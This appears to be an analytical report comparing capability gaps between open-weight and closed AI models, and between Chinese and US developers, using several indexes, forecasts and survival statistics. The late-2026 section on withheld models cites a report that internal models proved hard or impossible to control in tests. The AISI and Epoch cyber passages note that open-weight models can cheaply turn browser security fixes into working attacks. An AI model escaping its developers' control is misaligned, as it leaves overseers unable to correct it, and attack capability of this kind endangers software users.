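| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 12% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 3% |

Under the 5% rule, Kimi K2.6 has caught up with GPT-5.2 Pro but not with GPT-5.3 Codex. 4 February was the last day when the closed record holder was not significantly better than Kimi K2.6, so the gap on 1 May is 86 days. If Kimi K2.6 must have the higher score, it has caught up only with GPT-5. The last day when the closed record holder scored lower than Kimi K2.6 was 17 November, so the gap is 165 days.

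#### Why the average is four months or six

The average lag Epoch AI reports is four months under the 5% rule, but requiring a higher score raises it to six months. The 5% rule favors the follower because it counts a model as level even if it would probably lose the comparison, as long as it has some chance of winning.

The measured gap would therefore shrink if Epoch AI had fewer benchmark results for open-weight models, even if the models were no better. Their scores would vary more between repeats, so they would come out ahead more often. So four months is close to the shortest gap the data allow, and six months is the better single estimate of how long ago closed models had the same ability.

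Even six months may underestimate the lag, because open-weight developers seem to tune their models more to public tests and the index leaves out closed models that outsiders can't test.

The average also depends on few releases, even though it covers 148 days. In Epoch AI's data, only four open-weight models led during that time: DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. If Moonshot had released one of its two Kimi models a month later, the average would have been noticeably different.

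### Months and points

The gaps described so far are measured in time, which is the horizontal distance on a chart of scores against dates. The vertical gap is the difference between two groups' best scores on the same day. It is easier to calculate because it needs no rule for when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI's average vertical gap for early 2026 was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

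If the leader's scores rise steadily, one gap converts into the other:

gap in months ≈ 12 × gap in points ÷ leader's points per year

At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap corresponds to a lag of 6.9 months. This is another reason to prefer a central estimate of six months rather than four. Epoch AI's earlier figures, from October 2025, have the same mismatch, with a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

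Converting a gap from points to months depends heavily on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 6 points a year for models without trained reasoning and by 14 a year once reasoning models arrived in September 2024. A 7-point gap therefore equals 14 months at the old pace and six at the new one. A group that stayed 7 points behind would seem to have caught up by eight months, only because the leader sped up.

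The horizontal gap has a different weakness because it takes no account of new records. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, five days after the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Kimi's gap in days kept growing by one a day, because the first closed model to reach its level was still Claude Fable 5.1. In points, however, Kimi was 31 behind the new leader, which scored 368. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a similar warning about GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that came out 3.4 months after a closed model of the same level. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.

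Gaps in points are not comparable between indexes, because each index has its own units. For example, o1 is about 20 points behind the best models of summer 2026 on the ECI, but 700 points behind the frontier on a scale that the blogger datamager built from Artificial Analysis' results.

### Neighbouring models and trend lines

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a good model for comparing the methods because people measured its gap in so many ways. The gap depends partly on which date counts as the model's release. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026, but Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that the weights would follow on 27 July. Raschka counts to the release of the weights and gets 95 days, which implies a start date of 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Counting to the launch gives 84 days.

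scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, compared Kimi K3 with American models from the day of the launch. Companies release new models weeks or months apart, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. Counting from the leader's model just below makes the gap too long, and counting from the one just above makes it too short. scaling01 reports both, as a bracket.

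Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 a score of 57 on the Intelligence Index. The closed models scoring just below and just above it were Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, so the lag was between 1.2 and 1.6 months. On the ECI, the corresponding models were GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Raschka's method of looking back always gives the short end of the range, because it finds the first closed model that scored at least as high as the follower.

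#### Fitting lines instead

scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's record-breaking models and measure the distance between the lines. This gives 2.9 months on the Intelligence Index and 6.1 months on the ECI. A fitted line uses the whole history, so one lucky or badly timed release matters less, and the slopes show whether the gap is growing. The disadvantage is that a line hides sudden changes. If Kimi K3 was the start of faster progress in China, the fitted line would take several more releases to show it.

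Another method draws a line for the leader alone. On Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, the frontier reached Kimi K3's ECI of 157.3 around 10 February, 5.1 months before that model's launch. scaling01's estimate of 6.1 months is longer partly because it treats Kimi K3 as one point on a Chinese trend and because scaling01 had to use an early ECI of 155.5.

Individual models can be well above or below the trend line. For a new frontier model released on 16 July 2026, Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval runs from 160.2 to 168.6, a range of more than 8 points, or about seven months of progress. A trend line is useful for describing a whole period, but it gives only a rough idea of how far behind one model is.

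The choice of data matters even more when someone extends the lines. In the same week, scaling01 applied the same method to the Intelligence Index and the ECI. The two countries' lines cross in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index, with China ahead afterwards, but they never cross on the ECI.

#### Why the two indexes disagree

Artificial Analysis chooses the weights in its Intelligence Index by hand. According to scaling01, 58% of the weight goes to short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a job in several steps. Kimi K3 was very good at these but much weaker at hard mathematics. On FrontierMath, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. scaling01 regards the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a measure of general ability, which seems fair. A customer choosing a coding assistant could reasonably say that Kimi K3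 was five weeks behind. The ECI's figure of about five months is a better estimate of how far Moonshot was behind in general.

The lag measured back from the launch also differs between Artificial Analysis' own indexes, at 37 days on the Intelligence Index and 84 days on the Progress Index. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate of general capability, so it is closer in design to the ECI.

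#### Scoring a model in its first week

scaling01 wrote a day after the launch, when Kimi K3 had no official ECI, and first estimated one from its Intelligence Index score. A straight-line conversion works badly because the Intelligence Index cannot go above 100 and the ECI has no maximum. scaling01 therefore converted each Intelligence Index score p, as a share of 100, to ln(p / (1 − p)) before fitting the line, which cut the average error by 37%. The estimate was 158.3. Calculating an ECI directly from the first benchmark results gave 155.5, and Epoch AI's figure in September was 157.3.

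Both models' scores should always come from the same version of the index, because scores can change between versions. Claude Fable 5 had an ECI of 160 when scaling01 wrote and 162.5 in September, a slightly larger gain than Kimi K3's. Putting Kimi K3's newer score into the older calculation would therefore make it look as if Kimi K3 had caught up by almost two points.

### Looking forward

All these gaps are backward-looking, because they measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current ability. To estimate its lead time, a company needs the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current ability. Calculating that gap requires a forecast.

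The two are equal only if both groups improve at the same speed. Suppose the follower is v points behind, the leader gains g points a year and the follower gains f. Then

backward-looking gap = v ÷ g, and forward-looking gap = v ÷ f

Suppose a follower scores v = 7 points below the leader, the leader gains g = 14 points a year and the follower gains f = 10. The leader had the follower's current score six months ago, so the backward-looking gap is six months. The follower will reach the leader's current score in 8.4 months, which is the forward-looking gap. When the leader is improving faster than the follower, the backward-looking gap underestimates how long the follower will take to match the leader's current score.

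scaling01 forecast when Chinese developers would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026. Mythos Preview had no ECI score, so scaling01 converted Anthropic's own figure and got 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year. Extending that line gives a match on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after the announcement. The line for the best Chinese models from any company reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, after 11 months. The 90% interval around the later date runs from 8.7 to 14.4 months, and it treats Mythos Preview's score as exactly known, so the true uncertainty is larger.

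These forecasts count from Anthropic's announcement. Counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff first had an early version, adds 42 days and makes them about 10 months for Moonshot's line and 12.4 months for the Chinese line. Counting from the day Kimi K3 launched, Anthropic's remaining lead would be 5.3 months by Moonshot's line and 7.7 months by the Chinese line.

The table collects the results for Kimi K3. Except where it says otherwise, the backward-looking gaps end at the launch on 16 July.

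| Method | Index | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| First closed model with at least the same score | Intelligence Index | 1.2 months |
| First closed model with at least the same score | Progress Index | 2.8 months (3.1 to the release of the weights) |
| First closed model with at least the same score | ECI | 4.4 months |
| Bracket from neighbouring models | Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Bracket from neighbouring models | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
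| Distance between trend lines | Intelligence Index | 2.9 months |
| Distance between trend lines | ECI | 6.1 months |
| Epoch AI's 5% rule | ECI | 2.8 months, if GPT-5.5 Pro was the first significantly better model |
| Points below Claude Fable 5, the best public model | ECI | 5.2 points, or 4.4 months at 14 points a year |
| Forward to Mythos Preview's level, Moonshot's trend | ECI | 8.6 months |
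| Forward to Mythos Preview's level, Chinese trend | ECI | 11 months |

The row for the 5% rule is conditional because the test needs the results from Epoch AI's individual repeat runs, and the published error ranges for Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap slightly.

Later releases offer a partial check on the forecasts. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index, since the earliest closed model Raschka found at its level was Fable 5.1. scaling01 put Fable 5 and Mythos Preview within about a point of each other on the ECI. If they are also about equal on the Progress Index, Moonshot matched Mythos Preview by 4 November, at most 6.9 months after the announcement. That is earlier than both central forecasts and three days before scaling01's 90% interval for Moonshot (7 November to 22 February). However, the forecasts were for the ECI, and Kimi K3 was further behind on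 that index than on the Progress Index, so Moonshot may have matched Mythos Preview later on the ECI.

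## Measured gaps between open and closed models, countries and companies

Published estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about a month to about a year. Some of that variation reflects real changes in the gap since 2023, but much of it comes from researchers using different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

### Open and closed models on general tests

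In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about a year behind closed ones. That was reasonable at the time, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken 16 months to pass GPT-4.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The estimate covers January 2023 to October 2025 and uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each score that both groups had reached, Epoch AI measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it, then averaged over the range of scores.

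A good part of the fall from a year to 3.5 months must come from the change in method rather than faster catching up, because the later average also covers 2023 and 2024, the years behind the earlier estimate. In October 2025 Epoch AI treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. DeepSeek-V2 therefore counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. Llama 3.1 405B scored 128 and the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 130, so the gap counted as zero until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

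The four-month average from May 2026 is not clear evidence of a widening gap either, because it falls well within the October interval and Epoch AI had switched from averaging over scores to averaging over days.

One study measured the gap separately on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, instead of using a combined index. For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them on 20 January 2025, so the study recorded a gap of 4.3 months for each. The study has about 110 such gaps, and its latest estimates are four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones.

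This method works properly only if every important model has taken every test, which rarely happens. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether a missing model would probably have crossed a threshold first. They overruled it in several cases, always to include a data point. The first model to cross a threshold has also often scored a little above its true level by luck. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives the closed group more chances at a lucky score and may make the gap look longer than it is.

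### Public and private tests

The researchers suspect that open-weight developers train more on public test questions, or on tasks very like them. If so, the private tests measure the gap more accurately. The gap in real work could be even larger than the private tests show, because developers also train on the kinds of task those tests contain, and large closed companies have more customers whose use shows them what else to improve.

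However, three other things could lengthen the gap on private tests:

- To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies. Some hosts may run the models slightly wrong, which would lower the scores.
- Some private tests were less private for closed developers. OpenAI had access to material from the mathematics test FrontierMath, and ARC Prize had to send its puzzles through the companies' own services to test their models.
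- The two sets of tests cover different abilities. All three benchmarks that the researchers class as reasoning are private, so a weakness in reasoning would look the same as a weakness on unseen questions.

The true gap in general ability is therefore probably longer than four to six months and somewhat shorter than eight to ten.

### One model with four different lags

DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and testers disagreed widely about how far behind it was. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found the smallest gap on record. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports results from two kinds of cyber test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, combined several benchmarks into one measure of capability.

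| Tester and test | Closed model used for comparison | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, Intelligence Index | Level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated attack on a company network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 7 months or more |
| CAISI, combined benchmarks | The US frontier | About 8 months |

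Every row has the same model and release date, so the choice of test alone can more than triple the measured lag. The shortest lag comes from an index that gives more than half its weight to coding and agent tasks, where open-weight developers have improved most.

### Cyberattacks and furniture

AISI concluded in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. The range comes mainly from GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

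AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has only a few of them. The step count also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Comparing models under equal limits on text also leaves out a difference in price. A full-length run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could try about 70 times with DeepSeek's model for the price of one run with Anthropic's. On tasks where a model succeeds only occasionally, the extra attempts would make up for part of the lag.

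In AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The newer range overlaps with that one and is based on two models. It also compares those two models with closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. A backward-looking gap is slow to reflect such a jump. CAISI likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

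Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026) includes a later estimate, made on 16 October, that puts the gap at six to seven months, using a version of Epoch AI's index built from cyber tests. The best open-weight model was by then GLM-5.3. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the gap grew after April, although the gap would be expected to grow after a jump at the frontier. Epoch AI found that, despite the lag, GLM-5.3 could still do harm by turning security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

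The gap was about seven months in a very different test, which Epoch AI published in September 2026. Models looked at 60 photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture during assembly and answered questions testing visual and spatial reasoning. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If that rise was steady, a seven-month lag corresponds to about 36 percentage points, so a model that far behind the best would score about 44% instead of 80%.

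### The United States and China

From 2023 to December 2025, American companies built every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model and counted back to the last day when the leading American model was no better. It treated scores within one ECI point of each other as equal. The longest gap, 14 months, ended in May 2024 when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

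Epoch AI's average gap is seven months between China and the US, and 3.5 months between open and closed models. This seems odd at first, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and nearly all leading American ones are closed. There are two likely reasons for the difference.

Meta's Llama models were American, so they shortened the gap between open and closed models without helping China catch up. The 17-benchmark study supports this explanation. Counting only Chinese open-weight models barely changed its results for the period after Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, but made the earlier gap notably longer.

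The other reason the country comparison shows longer gaps is that its rule for ties is stricter. Under the October 2025 rule, a model could be two ECI points behind and still count as level. One point equals about 26 days of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

The gap was a little below its average by the spring of 2026. Applying the one-point rule to the ECI scores that Epoch AI published that May gives a gap of 165 days, or 5.4 months, on 1 May, when the best Chinese model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

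### Leading companies

Rival American companies match one another much sooner. The table covers nine models that led the ECI when they came out, using the May 2026 scores. A match means a score at least as high, and "more than" marks a model that nobody in that column had matched by 28 May 2026.

| Leading model | Release | ECI | First match by another company | First match by an open-weight model |
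|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 | 84 days (Grok 4) | 286 days (Kimi K2.5) |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 147.4 | 29 days (GPT-5) | 202 days (Kimi K2.5) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 103 days (Gemini 3 Pro) | 256 days (Kimi K2.6) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 23 days (GPT-5.2) | more than 191 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 56 days (Claude Opus 4.6) | more than 168 days |
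| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 14 days (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | more than 112 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 14 days (GPT-5.4 Pro) | more than 98 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | more than 84 days | more than 84 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | more than 35 days | more than 35 days |

The median time for another company to match a model is between 35 and 56 days, regardless of how long the last two models stayed ahead. For the three models matched by both another company and an open-weight developer, the other company took 72 days on average and the open-weight developer took 248.

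These lags run from a model's release to the first match, so they are not directly comparable with backward-looking gaps such as the four-month average. Each lag is also the time taken by the fastest of several rivals, so a particular rival usually takes longer. OpenAI, for instance, matched Gemini 3 Pro in 23 days, while Anthropic took 79. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 when it came out on 8 April 2026, a level that Anthropic and OpenAI had both passed 62 days earlier.

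The scores are so close that small changes in them can alter individual rows. The error range is 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 150.9 to 161.2 for GPT-5.2, so we can't tell from the data which model was better. In the scores Epoch AI used for its comparison of countries, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2. With those scores, OpenAI would not have matched Gemini 3 Pro in December, and the first match would have come on 5 February, after 79 days.

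Anthropic's time to match GPT-5 depends just as much on what counts as a match. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5 and scored 0.11 points lower. Anthropic took 109 days if that score is close enough and 182 days if it isn't.

The table also leaves out models that outsiders could not test. If scaling01's estimate of 161 for Claude Mythos Preview is right, Anthropic matched GPT-5.4 Pro within 33 days and GPT-5.5 Pro never led.

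### Is the gap shrinking?

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open-weight developers have needed half as long to catch up in each new era of AI as in the one before. They divide the period since 2022 into the early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras. They use a different set of benchmarks for each era because benchmarks stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. They combine each set into a composite score, weighting the benchmarks equally and setting the era's best result to 100.

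The table shows how long an open-weight model took to pass the closed model that began each era. The 17 months are counted from March 2023, on the assumption that the first era began when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers that month. The last column is the catch-up time divided by the average time between frontier releases in that era.

| Era | Closed model | First open-weight model to pass it | Catch-up time | Time between frontier releases | Releases during catch-up |
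|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

The halving depends on three data points, and at least two of them could easily be different. For the reasoning era, Cloutier and colleagues measure the lag up to the May 2025 version of R1, which gives 8.5 months. In the 17-benchmark study, the original R1 crossed several of the same thresholds as o1-preview in January, after 4.3 months. Other tests are less favourable to R1. On the Progress Index, Raschka's 130-day lag for R1 equals the time since o1-preview's release, so o1-preview was level with R1 or slightly ahead. A fair range for this middle era is 4.3 to 8.5 months.

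Cloutier and colleagues start the agentic era with Claude Opus 4.5 because most experts they know regard it as the first reliable agent, although GPT-5.2 did better on SemiAnalysis's own benchmarks. Open-weight developers took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If the three figures were 17, 4.3 and 6 months, the gap would have shrunk and then grown.

Even if the halving is real, the last column suggests that the whole field sped up. Closed developers released two to three frontier models during each catch-up period, so by that count open-weight developers were no closer in 2026 than in 2024. The gap in months is the useful measure for somebody who wants to know when a given ability will be freely available, but the number of releases may matter more to a closed company trying to stay ahead of free competitors.

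Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge limits to their scores. Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on their composite, but they prefer Fable for daily work. They also note that developers can easily build training tasks that closely imitate a public benchmark.

Other observers also see a shorter gap. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (2026), a commentary written at that model's launch, puts the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a much-debated six to nine. yaroslavvb found that the gap on the Intelligence Index peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to 2 to 3.5 months by June 2026.

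In the 17-benchmark study, by contrast, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. DeepSeek V3 and R1 came out less than four weeks apart, so the gap on the Intelligence Index was widest at about the time the gap on the 17 benchmarks was near its narrowest. A trend line starting at the turn of 2025 therefore falls on the Intelligence Index and rises on the 17 benchmarks.

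Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a different measure, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, estimated a lag of 4.4 months, so closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. It also found that the horizon doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla calls the calculation simplified and observes that the gap "resets every release cycle", which is a good reason to doubt that projection.

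### The forecast for 3 December 2026

On 22 June 2026, Dborin (2026) made a prediction precise enough to check. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* fitted a straight line to the gap between open and closed models on the Intelligence Index. The gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin is a founder of Doubleword, an AI vendor.

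Dborin had little confidence in the date. In the same post, Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis and found that the average gap had stayed almost flat at just under five months. The gap on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the gap on most other measures had grown moderately. The coding drop probably explains much of the decline on the Intelligence Index, which gives coding a lot of weight. But the 18 measures overlap. Four are composite indexes, and several others pair up as two versions of the same test, so the flat average is weaker evidence than 18 separate results would be.

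For a while, the forecast seemed accurate. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53.

The gap on the Intelligence Index had not closed by 3 December. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Claude Opus 5.5 had been ahead of it since 23 October at the latest, so the lag was at least 41 days by 3 December. Raschka calculated a lag of 93 days on the Progress Index.

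The gap in points moved too unevenly over the year for a straight line to forecast it well. In late April 2026 the best open-weight models were six points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The gap was nine points in June and three at both the start of September and late October, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Artificial Analysis changed the index during the year, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but a single release on either side was enough to move the gap more than the trend would have in several months.

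## Allowing for secret work and for discoveries not yet matched

An outsider often knows when two companies announced their models but not how long each had its model before announcing it. For other discoveries, no rival has announced a match. Researchers can use ranges for the unknown delays and a method from medical statistics for the unmatched discoveries. Both give misleading answers if too much of the work stays secret.

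### When both concealment delays are unknown

Suppose a rival announces its match four months after the leader's announcement, and each company may have kept its model private for one to six months before announcing it. The internal lag is the public lag plus the leader's delay minus the rival's. It is shortest if the leader waited one month and the rival six, which gives 4 + 1 − 6 = −1 month, meaning the rival had its model a month before the leader. It is longest if the leader waited six months and the rival one, which gives 4 + 6 − 1 = 9 months.

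A range of one to six months is not exaggerated. OpenAI had GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, and DeepMind had Gopher for about a year.

The extremes are unlikely because they require one company to have the shortest delay and the other the longest. If every delay from one to six months is equally likely and the two delays are unrelated, there is a 2% chance that the company that went public second made the discovery first, and a 90% chance that the internal lag is between 0.6 and 7.4 months. But an outsider usually can't check those assumptions. The wider range of −1 to 9 months assumes only that each delay is between one and six months.

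Even a little extra information narrows the range a lot:

| What the outsider knows about the delays | Internal lag if the public lag is 4 months |
|---|---|
| Each was between 1 and 6 months | −1 to 9 months |
| The leader's was 2 months, the rival's between 1 and 6 | 0 to 5 months |
| The rival's was 2 months, the leader's between 1 and 6 | 3 to 8 months |
| They differed by at most 2 months | 2 to 6 months |
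| They were equal | 4 months |

If the longest and shortest plausible delays are w months apart, the internal lag can differ from the public one by up to w months in either direction. The order of announcements is therefore certain to match the order of discovery only if the public lag is longer than w. Leading companies have typically matched one another within a month or two of release, so if their delays can differ by two months, announcements don't reliably show which company was first.

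Averaging over many pairs of companies reduces the random part of this error. Under the same assumptions, the 90% margin of error is 3.4 months for one pair and about 1.1 months for the average of nine unrelated pairs. But averaging doesn't remove the error caused by a consistent difference between leaders and followers. If leaders usually test their models for three months longer than followers do, the average public lag will be three months too short, no matter how many pairs it includes.

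### Models held back in late 2026

The hidden part of the lag currently seems large. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had private models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

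OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Neither reply contradicts the claim that the companies have stronger models in private.

Anthropic also said that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to allow for more security. Postponing training reduces a company's lead, because its own staff get the model later too, whereas postponing a release hides the lead.

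Mills's sources are anonymous, and the article gives no test scores to show what "far more powerful" means. The companies' own published figures suggest that their internal models were a few months ahead of their public ones. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 6.9 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which is almost three months of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. OpenAI's unreleased model was a little over two months ahead, measured by pre-training loss.

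But a general score can miss a large advance in one field. Mills recounts that one of Anthropic's mathematicians used an unreleased version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and then presented it. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's ability from the proof, so the ability is publicly known even though the model is unreleased.

An outside evaluator could measure the gaps between companies' internal models without knowing how long each company keeps its discoveries secret. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk report it published that spring or early summer. Someone with that access could give all four companies' models the same tests in the same week. The companies might not let the evaluator publish the results, as Anthropic's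 redactions to METR's autumn assessment suggest. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full access would not settle every question.

### How withheld models change a published gap

Most published comparisons include only models that outsiders can test. For instance, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models. Epoch AI's table of May 2026 includes an unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, but gives it no index score, so the system does not affect the frontier or the four-month gap between open-weight and closed models, however good it is.

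If a company releases every model after a similar delay, the published gap is wrong by a roughly constant amount. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was 93 days behind on 3 December, counting from the release of Claude Fable 5.1. If Anthropic's staff had used Fable 5.1 for six weeks before its release, they had reached Kimi's level 135 days before 3 December. Moonshot may also have had a better model in private by then, which would reduce the gap.

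The error grows if companies stop releasing their best models altogether. Suppose closed models improve by 14 points a year and open-weight models follow six months, or 7 points, behind. Suppose closed developers later start keeping every new model private, but both groups keep improving at the same rate.

| Months since the last closed release | Published gap in points | Published backward-looking gap | Real gap |
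|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 months | 7 points, 6 months |
| 3 | 3.5 | 6 months | 7 points, 6 months |
| 6 | 0 | 6 months | 7 points, 6 months |
| 9 | −3.5 | None, because open-weight models appear to lead | 7 points, 6 months |

The gap in points starts to shrink immediately, as though open-weight developers were catching up. The gap in months depends on when closed developers released their older models, so it stays correct for half a year, but then it disappears. A sudden fall in a published gap is therefore weak evidence that open-weight developers are catching up if closed developers have also become slower to release models.

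### Discoveries that no rival is known to have matched

A discovery that nobody has matched after six months has a lag of more than six months. Statisticians call such a case right-censored, because observation stopped before the event happened. Leaving these cases out makes the typical lag look too short, since the discoveries that take longest to match are the most likely to be missing.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses unmatched cases for as long as somebody observed them. Medical researchers use it for patients who are still alive when a study ends. Each time a match occurs, one calculates the share of the cases still under observation that remained unmatched, and then multiplies these shares together:

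S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ) over all match times up to t

S(t) is the estimated share of discoveries still unmatched after time t. For each match time, dᵢ is the number of discoveries matched then, and nᵢ is the number that were unmatched and under observation just before.

In a hypothetical example with five discoveries, rivals matched three after 2, 4 and 7 months. The other two were still unmatched when observation ended, one after 6 months and one after 12.

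| Month | What happened | Cases under observation just before | Estimated share still unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A rival matched a discovery | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 4 | A rival matched a discovery | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 6 | Observation of an unmatched case ended | 3 | 60% |
| 7 | A rival matched a discovery | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| 12 | Observation of an unmatched case ended | 1 | 30% |

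The median lag is 7 months, the first time at which the unmatched share falls to 50% or less. Using only the three matched cases would give a median of 4 months. Treating the last day of observation as a match would give 6 months, which is also too short.

Five cases are far too few for a precise answer. A common formula gives a 95% interval of 1% to 72% for the share still unmatched after month 7. The interval for the median time to a match starts at 2 months and has no upper limit.

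#### Applying the method to real lags

Of the nine models that led Epoch AI's index on release between April 2025 and April 2026, other companies had matched seven by late May 2026, with a median lag of 29 days. Including the two unmatched models raises the median to 56 days.

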